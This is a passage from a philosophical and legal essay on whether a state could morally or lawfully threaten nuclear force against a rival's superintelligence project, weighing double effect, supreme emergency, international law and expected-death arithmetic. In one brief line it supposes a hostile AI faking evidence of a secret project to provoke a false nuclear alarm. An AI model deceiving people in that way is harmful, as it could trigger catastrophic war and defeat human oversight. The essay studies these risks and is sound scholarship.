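McMahan describes a common test for whether an attacker intends civilian deaths, which is whether the attack would have worked less well if no civilians had been there. A strike on the facility would have worked just as well, so by this test the deaths are not intended. But he also quotes *The Church and the Bomb*, a 1982 British church report, on using small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield. The report argued that the deaths of people living nearby would not be incidental, because killing them was part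 of "what one is aiming to do" in choosing such a weapon. This stretches the word "aiming", since a commander might be glad to learn that everyone had left. But it is reasonable to be suspicious of anyone who picks a weapon that is certain to kill thousands of people and then calls their deaths incidental.

The engineers complicate the test because they could start again somewhere else if Aldia struck at night, while they were at home. If Aldia attacked at noon to kill them so that they could not rebuild, it would be using their deaths as a means, and the doctrine of double effect would not excuse the attack. Aldia would have to argue that the engineers had made themselves liable to attack.

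The condition about importance does little to restrain Aldia. If extinction is likely enough, preventing it outweighs almost any number of deaths, so the doctrine could permit a nuclear strike that destroyed a city of five million along with the data centre. Walzer thought the traditional doctrine was too permissive even in ordinary wars, so he added a requirement that soldiers try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some danger to themselves in doing so.

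One of his examples is the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies feared would help Germany build an atomic bomb. They sent commandos, partly to spare the Norwegians who lived nearby, although this was much more dangerous for the attackers than bombing. Dozens of men died in one attempt, but another succeeded in 1943 without killing anyone. When the plant resumed production, American bombers attacked it and killed more than twenty civilians.

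By this standard, Aldia would have to try sabotage or ordinary bombs before a nuclear weapon, even if that meant losing many of its own pilots. Walzer also argued that a nuclear weapon small enough to spare civilians would have no advantage over ordinary explosives, and that a larger one would erase the distinction between military and civilian targets. He was thinking of armies in Europe, and a data centre deep under a mountain might be an exception because ordinary bombs might not reach it. But a nuclear explosion in the ground throws up a great deal of radioactive debris, so the case for the strike is strongest if the mountain is remote and the wind is blowing away from the nearest town.

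### Deaths that a government counts on

Ramsey wanted to keep nuclear deterrence without threatening murder. He proposed that the United States plan to attack only military targets. He argued that such a war would still kill enough civilians to deter an enemy. As Walzer explains the proposal, American leaders could honestly say that they did not intend those deaths and would avoid them if they could.

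Aldia could try the same thing if Borvia's data centre were on the edge of a city of five million people. It would threaten to destroy only the computers, and leave Borvia's leaders to think about the danger to the city.

Walzer replied that anyone who designs such a strategy is responsible for the effects it depends on so heavily. The test about absent civilians shows that if the city were empty, the strike would work just as well, but the threat would frighten Borvia much less. So although the deaths are a side effect of the strike, the danger of those deaths is how the threat deters Borvia. Ramsey could answer that Aldia is only pointing out a fact, and that a government may be glad of a side effect without aiming at it. That answer holds if the prospect of losing the data centre would deter Borvia anyway. If Aldia is relying on the danger to the city, its people can still complain that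 Aldia is using them as hostages, even if it calls their deaths "collateral".

Ramsey also claimed that "the threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat". Killing a million people to destroy one missile base would be disproportionate, but he thought that threatening to do so might not be, because the threat could preserve world peace. Walzer objected that this argument removes any limit on how many deaths a government may threaten, as long as it does not aim at the victims. Aldia would need Ramsey's argument less, because destroying the data centre during training could itself prevent the catastrophe that the threat was meant to prevent. If killing the people nearby would be disproportionate even to preventing that catastrophe, it is hard to see what larger good could justify threatening to kill them.

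In describing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres far from cities, as governments did with many missile silos, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. This suits their theory, in which the deterrent is the threat to the AI project. Moving data centres away from cities would weaken a deterrent that relied on the prospect of the collateral civilian deaths Ramsey described.

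A government might resist the proposal because an attacker would have fewer moral qualms about bombing a data centre in a desert. If Borvia kept its computers in the middle of a city for that reason, it would be using the city's residents as human shields. Borvia's leaders would deserve much of the blame if those residents died, but Aldia would still have to count their lives as heavily as anyone else's, since they did not choose where to put the data centre.

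### The law on threats

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another's territory or independence. The Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, or when the Security Council authorises it. Borvia has not attacked anyone, so Aldia would probably need the Council's authorisation, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

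The International Court of Justice (1996) considered nuclear threats in an advisory opinion, which is influential but not binding. The Court said that threats and uses of force "stand together", meaning that if using force in some situation would be illegal for any reason, threatening it is also illegal. Its examples of illegal threats included threatening a state to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths", and developing AI looks very much like an economic path. The Court added that no state, including those that defended deterrence, had suggested to it that threatening an illegal use of force could be lawful.

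This rule is stricter than the Wrongful Intentions Principle because it applies to a state's *declared* readiness to use force, so a prime minister who was secretly bluffing would still break it. It also makes no exception for Kavka's special deterrent situations. This strictness makes some sense, since other countries cannot know a leader's real intentions and have to prepare for the worst.

The Court also said that states must never make civilians the object of attack, and that a threat to use weapons in ways that break humanitarian law is itself contrary to that law. The threat against cities breaks these rules, but a nuclear strike on a remote facility is harder to judge. Britain told the Court that a small nuclear weapon might kill comparatively few civilians if it hit warships at sea or troops in a sparsely populated area. Other states argued that nuclear weapons could never distinguish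 civilians from soldiers, because nobody can control their effects. The Court did not settle this disagreement and declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice concluded that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. But it could not decide whether this was still true in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president cast the deciding vote. Three of the seven who voted against it thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case, so the tie does not mean that half the Court wanted to permit them.

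Aldia's lawyers would rely on this, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would end Aldia. But the Court left the question open. It was also discussing self-defence, and a training run is not an armed attack. Even if a broad reading of self-defence covered a strike during training, it could not cover destroying three cities after the system had escaped, because that would defend nobody.

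Article 51(2) of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I) bans violence, and threats of violence, whose "primary purpose" is to terrorise civilians. The Guide to Humanitarian Law cites a 2005 Red Cross study that treats this ban as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. Customary status matters because the United States has never ratified the Protocol, and Britain and France said when they joined that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons.

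The article may not cover Aldia's threat, because it applies in armed conflicts and Aldia and Borvia are at peace. Aldia could also argue that it wanted to frighten a few people in the government, and that it didn't matter whether the public was terrified. This is more believable if the threat is private and Borvia is a dictatorship. If Aldia announced the threat in the hope that frightened Borvians would force their government to give in, spreading terror would be much closer to its main purpose.

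The clearest prohibition is in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017. It forbids members to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. More than seventy countries have joined, but no country with nuclear weapons has, so it would not bind Aldia.

None of this proves that the threat would be morally wrong, since few people think complying with the UN Charter matters more than human survival. But many supporters of a ban on superintelligence want a treaty that frightened governments will trust, and it would be hard to win that trust while enforcing the treaty with threats that broke older ones.

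### The data-centre strikes of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, news reports said that Iranian drones had hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that Iran had damaged another in Bahrain. Moffet and Travers, who study the law of war at Queen's University Belfast, say people believe this was the first direct military attack on a big American cloud company. Two days later, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

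Iran said that the data centres in the Gulf had supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. An object counts as a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers found no public evidence that the Gulf sites met this standard, and thought the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. They did not have enough information to reach a conclusion about the strikes in Tehran, but thought these also risked being unlawful.

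Armed forces now rent computing from the same companies as everyone else, so one building may store targeting data for an army and patient records for a hospital. It may also serve banks and the operators of power and water systems. Banks in the Emirates reported outages after the attacks. A hacker might be able to disable only the military servers, but a bomb can do that only if they are in a separate building. Moffet and Travers conclude that attacking data centres is generally illegal, and that governments have a duty to separate military from civilian computing.

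"Generally" may be too strong. If an army runs its operations from a data centre, the usual legal view is that the building becomes a military target, and the harm to its civilian customers then matters to whether the attack is proportionate. But Moffet and Travers are right that this harm is easy to underestimate, because the victims may be patients in a hospital far from the explosion.

Destroying a data centre that only trained AI could do much less harm to the public, since it might have no hospitals or banks among its customers. But if a civilian company was using it to develop a commercial product, it would not meet the legal definition of a target, because it would make no contribution to military action. This would be true even if the product might cause human extinction.

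The attacks show that a state can damage a data centre with drones, which makes it harder to argue that stopping an exposed AI project would require a nuclear weapon. Because these countries were already fighting, the attacks provide little evidence about whether bombing a data centre would start a war, which was VICE's objection to Yudkowsky.

### Public attitudes to killing civilians

Governments might find more public support for killing civilians than the law suggests. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reported an experiment designed to give Americans a choice like President Truman's in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of the public read a made-up news story about a war with Iran. In the story, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest's *Americans Support Use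 of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The president could send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

When a nuclear bomb would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians, 56% preferred it to the invasion. In a separate group told that ordinary bombs would kill the same number, 67% preferred the bombing, as Sagan and Valentino recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* In another version, 60% said they would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million civilians (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017). So the use of a nuclear weapon reduced support somewhat, but the number of civilian deaths made little difference.

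Most of those who favoured the nuclear attack said the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government. This is a poor argument even in the scenario, since unarmed people can rarely overthrow a dictatorship and many of the dead would be children. The argument would be even worse if the attack were over an AI project the civilians had never heard of.

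Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated one of the main questions with some changes and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They suspected that the original experiment had pushed people towards killing civilians by offering only two bad options. They asked some people to think about law or ethics before answering, and these people were much less likely to approve of attacking the city (UMass Amherst). They also asked one group to say in their own words what they would do as president (OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*). They concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose doing so in a real war.

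A larger experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), used the Iran story with 2,957 Americans in 2024 and varied the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. Only about 14% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the story mentioned no military deaths, but 50% did when the expected military deaths were 40,000. For a strike that would kill two million civilians, support rose from about 15% to 36%. Overall, about 70% of the answers favoured continuing the ground war. Support was therefore lower than in 2015, although the samples are not strictly comparable because this one came from a paid online panel with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

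The experiment also tested what happens when people see a worse option. Among participants who first considered only the strike that would kill two million people, 27.6% supported it. The researchers then added a strike that would kill 100,000, and total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Similarly, if one adviser in a debate about AI proposes threatening three cities, another who proposes a nuclear strike on a data centre may sound moderate, although everyone in the room would have thought the idea mad a week earlier.

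None of these experiments asked about AI, and it is hard to guess what people would say about it. The story without military deaths is closest to the AI case in one way, because bombing Borvia would not save any soldiers, but its participants did not think the human race was in danger.

No answers would show that the attack was permissible. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. By 2015, only 46% thought they had been right, as Stanford News reports. If the bombings were permissible in 1945, a change in opinion could not have made them wrong. The pollsters also asked only people on the side that dropped the bombs, and the people of Hiroshima might have answered differently.

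The surveys are more useful for judging how dangerous a threat would be. Sagan and Valentino doubt that public opinion would seriously restrain a president considering nuclear weapons in a war. If they are right, a threat against Borvia's cities would be more credible, and the people living there would have more reason to be afraid.

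## Whether averting catastrophe could justify the threat

A person could accept that deliberately killing civilians is a terrible wrong, and that the people of Borvia's cities have done nothing to deserve it, and still think Aldia should threaten them. The best argument for this has three premises:

1. Human extinction would be far worse than a nuclear war.
2. Aldia's threat would make extinction less likely.
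3. Moral prohibitions, including the one against intending to kill innocent people, give way when enough is at stake.

Aldia is choosing between a policy that carries some risk of extinction and one that carries some risk of nuclear war. Few people would deny that extinction is worse, since even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is. Someone who would rather lose a leg than die still wouldn't have a leg removed to avoid a one in a million chance of death.

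The claim that the threat would help is less secure. Borvia might cancel its project, but it might instead move the computers somewhere secret, skip safety tests to finish sooner, or decide that it needs superintelligence to protect itself from Aldia. If the threat made extinction more likely, the other two premises would give Aldia no reason to threaten Borvia.

### Prohibitions that give way

Threshold deontology is the view that moral prohibitions bind until the harm of obeying them passes some very high level. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes a threshold constraint as a ban on a kind of act that holds only up to a certain point. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Many of them would hesitate to say so if the killing would save a million people, and threshold deontologists think this hesitation is reasonable.

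Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If you may kill one innocent person to save 1,000 others but not to save 999, it is hard to see how one more stranger could make the killing permissible. A threshold deontologist can reply that the line is vague, as many lines are, and that human extinction is beyond any sensible threshold.

That reply works when killing one person would certainly prevent extinction. Aldia's threat would endanger millions of people and only reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose the three cities have 10 million inhabitants, the threat has a 5% chance of ending in their deaths, and it lowers the chance of extinction by three percentage points. The threat then causes 500,000 expected deaths and prevents 240 million. A threshold deontologist who requires 1,000 lives saved for each innocent person killed would forbid it, because it would have to prevent 500 million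 deaths. One who requires only 100 would allow it, and nobody has a convincing argument for either number.

It is also doubtful that a threshold deontologist should use expected deaths at all. Killing one person for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a billion has the same expected benefit as killing one person to save a million for certain, but it seems much harder to justify. A threshold therefore has to specify how likely the harm must be as well as how large.

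### Walzer's supreme emergency

The best-known threshold in the ethics of war is Walzer's "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that a danger may override the immunity of civilians only if it is both imminent and of an extreme and horrifying kind. Imminent defeat in an ordinary war would not qualify, nor would the fear of something monstrous in the distant future.

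Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. By the summer of 1940 France had fallen, and Britain could strike at Germany only with bombers, which were too inaccurate to hit most targets smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Walzer thought a Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil, and concluded, with hesitation, that Britain may have been justified in bombing civilians while it had no other way to prevent one.

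This justification had lapsed by 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany and Britain could expect to survive without attacking civilians. Most of the bombing, including the destruction of Dresden in 1945, came later, and Walzer condemned it. He also denied that President Truman had faced a supreme emergency when he ordered the atomic bombings of Japan.

Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, because each superpower could destroy the other at any time. He therefore reluctantly accepted deterrence. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, quotes his explanation that carrying out the threat would be "so terrible that the threat seems in comparison to be morally defensible".

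Aldia's case differs from American deterrence, which was a response to nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union already had. Aldia would be adding a nuclear danger to a different one. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's exception partly because it is narrow. It covers only nations fighting a just war, and only attacks that are necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Aldia is not at war and, unlike Britain in 1940, still has other options, such as sabotage, sanctions or a strike on the data centre.

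Aldia's case is better than Britain's in one respect. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, reports an objection by Daniel Statman. Most people think we may save ourselves when either "we" or "they" must perish, and Statman argues that this has little to do with choosing the lesser evil. Aldia doesn't need to favor its own people in this way, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill Borvia's people too. Preventing it could therefore be the lesser evil from everyone's point of view.

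### Current estimates of the danger

Whether AI passes Walzer's tests depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' perspective (Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

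That survey is out of date, because the researchers were judging much weaker systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of experts from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Estimates for extinction would presumably be lower.

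Some people who build AI are much more worried. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from Yann LeCun's of less than 0.01% to Roman Yampolskiy's of 99.9%.

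Aldia's prime minister can't settle this by averaging the estimates, because some cover extinction, others include disempowerment, and others have no deadline. Axios also notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Asking an AI wouldn't help much either. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, they mostly answered close to 10%, but Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had already written.

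If a superintelligence would kill everyone, the danger passes Walzer's test of extremity, since it would be worse than anything he discussed. But the test concerns how bad a danger is. Nazi Germany was obviously dangerous in 1940, whereas the danger from superintelligence still rests on an argument. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown how hard it would be to give a superintelligence safe goals, whether a hostile one would defeat humanity, or what people would do before anyone built it. He adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. That is a good reason to regulate AI strictly, but a small chance of an extreme danger does not obviously permit everything that a large chance would.

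The evidence that a catastrophe may be near has become stronger. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Much of the worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. Conitzer (2026) says in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this idea was abstract until recently, but that current AI abilities in programming, mathematics and research make it seem plausible, and AI companies are starting to pursue it.

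The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disagrees. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that improving parts of a system under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself, and he expects people to remain responsible for the major new ideas. His doubts about self-sustaining improvement are reasonable, but recent progress makes it risky to rely on them. Kraus describes the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book as starting with a fictional AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Klainerman notes that the hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 included work on this problem, so a government can hardly assume that such systems are decades away.

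A prime minister could therefore reasonably believe that an AI catastrophe might happen within a few years. It would be harder to show that *Borvia's* project will cause it. The published estimates cover AI in general, over decades and across many companies and countries. If Borvia has one of ten similar projects, a 10% chance of catastrophe from all of them might mean only about 1% from Borvia's. Even with rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a much less severe catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%. In 1940, by contrast, Britain knew which army it faced and had already seen it conquer France.

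### Absolutists and false emergencies

Absolutists can accept all of these estimates. In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford University's plan to give Truman an honorary degree because he had ordered the killing of innocent people as a means to an end. She had little patience with opponents who ask whether you would boil a baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand is not enough. An absolutist can say that Aldia is responsible for what it does, and that Borvia would be responsible for building the superintelligence.

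Primoratz's *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* discusses both absolutists and people who would allow exceptions in extreme cases, and cites Hegel's warning that "let justice be done" should not be followed by "though the world perish". In most arguments about war, the world perishing is an exaggeration, but in Aldia's case it could literally happen. Many people who would refuse to bomb a city to win a war would find it hard to refuse if everyone would otherwise die.

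Absolutists also have a more practical reply. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, points out that a supreme emergency can change what counts as proportionate, so that leaders may take greater risks with civilian lives when attacking military targets but may still never aim at civilians. By analogy, Aldia could justify a more dangerous strike on the data centre than would usually be acceptable, and still refuse to threaten the cities. This reply is persuasive as long as Aldia can reach the data centre. If it can't, the absolutist has to say that some things are forbidden even to save everyone.

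Another worry is that any state can declare an emergency. Nathanson's *The supreme emergency exception* (2012) observes that a strict ban on attacking civilians would give us a strong basis for condemning all terrorism, and that Walzer weakens it by allowing an exception. *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009) argues that terrorists could use the same exception, although Walzer wants to exclude them. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* also considers whether our enemies could appeal to it.

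Borvia could also argue that averting catastrophe justifies a nuclear threat. Suppose its leaders fear that Aldia will use AI to destroy their society, and believe that only their own superintelligence can protect them. They could declare an emergency and threaten Aldia's cities unless Aldia stopped interfering. Each government would believe its own argument. An outsider could say that the government with better evidence was right, but neither government is likely to accept an outsider's judgement when it thinks its people are about to die.

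Supreme emergencies may still occur even if governments lie about them, just as self-defence is sometimes justified even though people lie about it. But a policeman who shoots a man and claims self-defence has to answer to a court. No court could examine Aldia's evidence before the threat caused a war, and there might be nobody to examine it afterwards. Waldron thinks Walzer was considering what ought to happen when the conditions that make ordinary restraint possible have broken down, rather than proposing to change the laws of war. If so, a government should not treat supreme emergency as a permission it can write into its plans years in advance.

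### Comparing expected deaths

A government that rejects absolutism still has to ask whether the threat would do more good than harm. The simplest way is to compare expected deaths. The threat lowers them only if

*fall in the chance of AI catastrophe × deaths in that catastrophe > chance that the threat leads to nuclear war × deaths in that war.*

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, and the threat would reduce the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 7%. The threat would then prevent an expected 240 million deaths from AI (3% of 8 billion). That is 4.8% of the deaths in a nuclear war, so the threat lowers total expected deaths if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below 4.8%.

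| Chance of AI catastrophe without and with the threat | Expected deaths prevented | Highest acceptable chance of a war killing 5 billion | Highest acceptable chance of a war killing 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 7% | 240 million | 4.8% | 24% |
| 1% and 0.7% | 24 million | 0.48% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% and 0.07% | 2.4 million | 0.048% | 0.24% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a nuclear threat would reduce the danger from AI, and the assumed reduction in each row is 30% of the original risk.

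The figure of 5 billion comes from *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia et al., 2022), which models a war between the United States and Russia in which burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The ruined harvests could starve more than 5 billion people within two years, many times more than the explosions would kill. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

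These results depend on how much soot the fires produce and on how people respond. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory argued that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Later critics have focused on the famine. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, but Rivers and colleagues (2024) found that continued trade and quick changes to farming could greatly reduce deaths. If nuclear war would kill fewer people than Xia and colleagues estimate, Aldia can accept a higher chance of it, as the last column of the table shows.

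The death toll from an AI catastrophe is just as uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey set its threshold for catastrophe at the death of a tenth of humanity. If the toll were only that high, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7% would prevent 24 million expected deaths, and the acceptable chance of a war killing 5 billion would fall to 0.48%.

A limit of 4.8% is also harder to meet than it may sound. Suppose Borvia's project accounts for three of the ten percentage points of danger, and other projects for the rest. If Aldia is certain to retaliate when the threat fails, and retaliation is certain to start a war that kills 5 billion people, the threat has to work more than about 95% of the time. If Borvia's project accounts for all ten points, the threat still has to work about 86% of the time. Aldia could relax these requirements by becoming less likely to retaliate,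 but Borvia would then have less reason to stop.

### If future generations count

So far the comparison includes only people alive today. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation, and vastly more people might live in the future than have ever lived.

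Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is one of our most important moral tasks, often make a similar argument. Suppose extinction would also prevent ten future generations of 8 billion people each. An AI catastrophe would then mean the loss of 88 billion lives, and lowering its probability from 10% to 7% would justify up to a 53% chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion. If extinction would prevent twenty generations instead of ten, the same reasoning would justify Aldia's threat even if it were certain to cause such a war.

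Twenty generations is a cautious figure by longtermist standards. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, it could support at least ten million billion future lives. Subtracting the 5 billion people killed in the war would hardly change that total.

The only risk of war that would still matter is that humanity might never recover. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10% chance of ending civilisation permanently, and that this would be as bad as extinction. A threat that lowers the risk of extinction from AI by three percentage points is then worth making only if it has less than a 30% chance of causing such a war. If the chance of permanent collapse after a war is only 1%, the threat is worth making even if it is certain to cause one.

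Some people will accept this conclusion, but it should make others suspicious of the reasoning behind it. If a threat reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would still save an expected ten million of Bostrom's future lives. Nobody could check whether a threat had made so small a difference. A leader who counted lives in this way could justify nearly any atrocity by connecting it to human survival, and a threshold deontologist who did so would have to abandon any prohibition whenever breaking it might slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

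Longtermists can fairly reply that many estimates of the danger from AI are not tiny, and that a 10% chance of extinction is not far-fetched. But the calculation depends on how much the threat would change that chance, and it may change it very little or even increase it. A country can be right to take a large risk seriously and still have no good reason to believe that threatening three cities would reduce it.

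Philosophers also disagree about whether we harm people by never bringing them into existence. The 5 billion people who would die in a war are alive now or soon will be. If Aldia did nothing and everyone died, future generations would never exist to lose anything. Many people still think their absence would be a tragedy, but it may not be the kind of loss that can justify killing someone. Even Kavka's assumption that very great utility overrides other considerations applies only to preventing disasters, not to producing benefits. It would therefore cover future generations only if their absence counted as a disaster.

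Longtermists do not have to support the threat either. William MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that naive calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. He also thought that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome.

### Costs missing from the comparison

A government that made the calculation just once would probably underestimate the danger of war, because the threat might have to stand for many years and each false alarm could start one. Aldia might mistake an unusual use of chips for a forbidden training run, or Borvia might mistake a missile test for an attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist’s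 Doctrine* describes the "fog of mutual misperception" during the Cuban missile crisis.

Suppose Aldia and Borvia have two false alarms a year, and each alarm has a 0.3% chance of starting a nuclear war. Over ten years the total chance of war is about 5.8%, more than the 4.8% Aldia could accept, even if its threat never fails. A hostile AI might also cause a false alarm by faking evidence of a secret project.

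Other states would probably imitate Aldia. If Aldia succeeded, they would learn that a nuclear power can stop a rival's technology by calling it an emergency and threatening retaliation. One might threaten a neighbour over a biology laboratory, and another over a space programme. Countries without nuclear weapons would have a new reason to want them. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examines the main arguments used since 1945 to justify acquiring nuclear weapons, including supreme emergency, and finds most of them badly flawed. Governments might use a bad argument anyway, particularly if it had worked for Aldia.

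This matters even to someone who cares only about consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that some consequentialists judge acts by whether they follow rules, and rules by their results. A rule that let governments threaten cities whenever they sincerely believed humanity was in danger would also let mistaken governments do so. If five nuclear powers each made a threat with an independent 2% chance of causing a war, the chance of at least one war would be almost 10%.

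The threat could also prevent an international agreement to pace AI research, which would be a better way to reduce the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Any agreement to do so would require governments to reveal where their chips are and how they are using them. Borvia would be unwilling to give Aldia a list of its data centres while Aldia was threatening to destroy its cities.

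There may be more support for an agreement than Aldia assumes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of surveyed national security professionals thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they could tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Suppose an agreement would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, and the threat would reduce it to 7% but make the agreement impossible. The threat would then reduce the chance of extinction by only one percentage point more than the agreement, so the acceptable chance of war would fall from 4.8% to 1.6%.

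### When the threat has failed

Suppose Aldia's estimates hold up against all of these objections. The threat reduces the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points and has only a 4% chance of causing a nuclear war, and there is no better option left to try. Aldia makes the threat. Borvia ignores it and builds the superintelligence.

Aldia had a reason to make the threat, because it would have prevented 240 million expected deaths. Destroying three cities can no longer prevent those deaths, so they are not a reason to carry out the threat.

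Threshold deontology leads to the same conclusion. It holds that a prohibition gives way when obeying it would lead to something terrible enough. Once the threat has failed, Aldia would cause no disaster by refusing to bomb the cities, so the prohibition on killing their people applies in full.

Walzer's exception doesn't help Aldia either. Britain bombed German cities in the hope of helping to defeat Germany. Walzer might have to consider bombing one of Borvia's cities to stop the training, in the extremely rare case that nothing else could. He could not defend destroying the cities after the system was complete, because the attack would do nothing to end the emergency, however desperate it had become.
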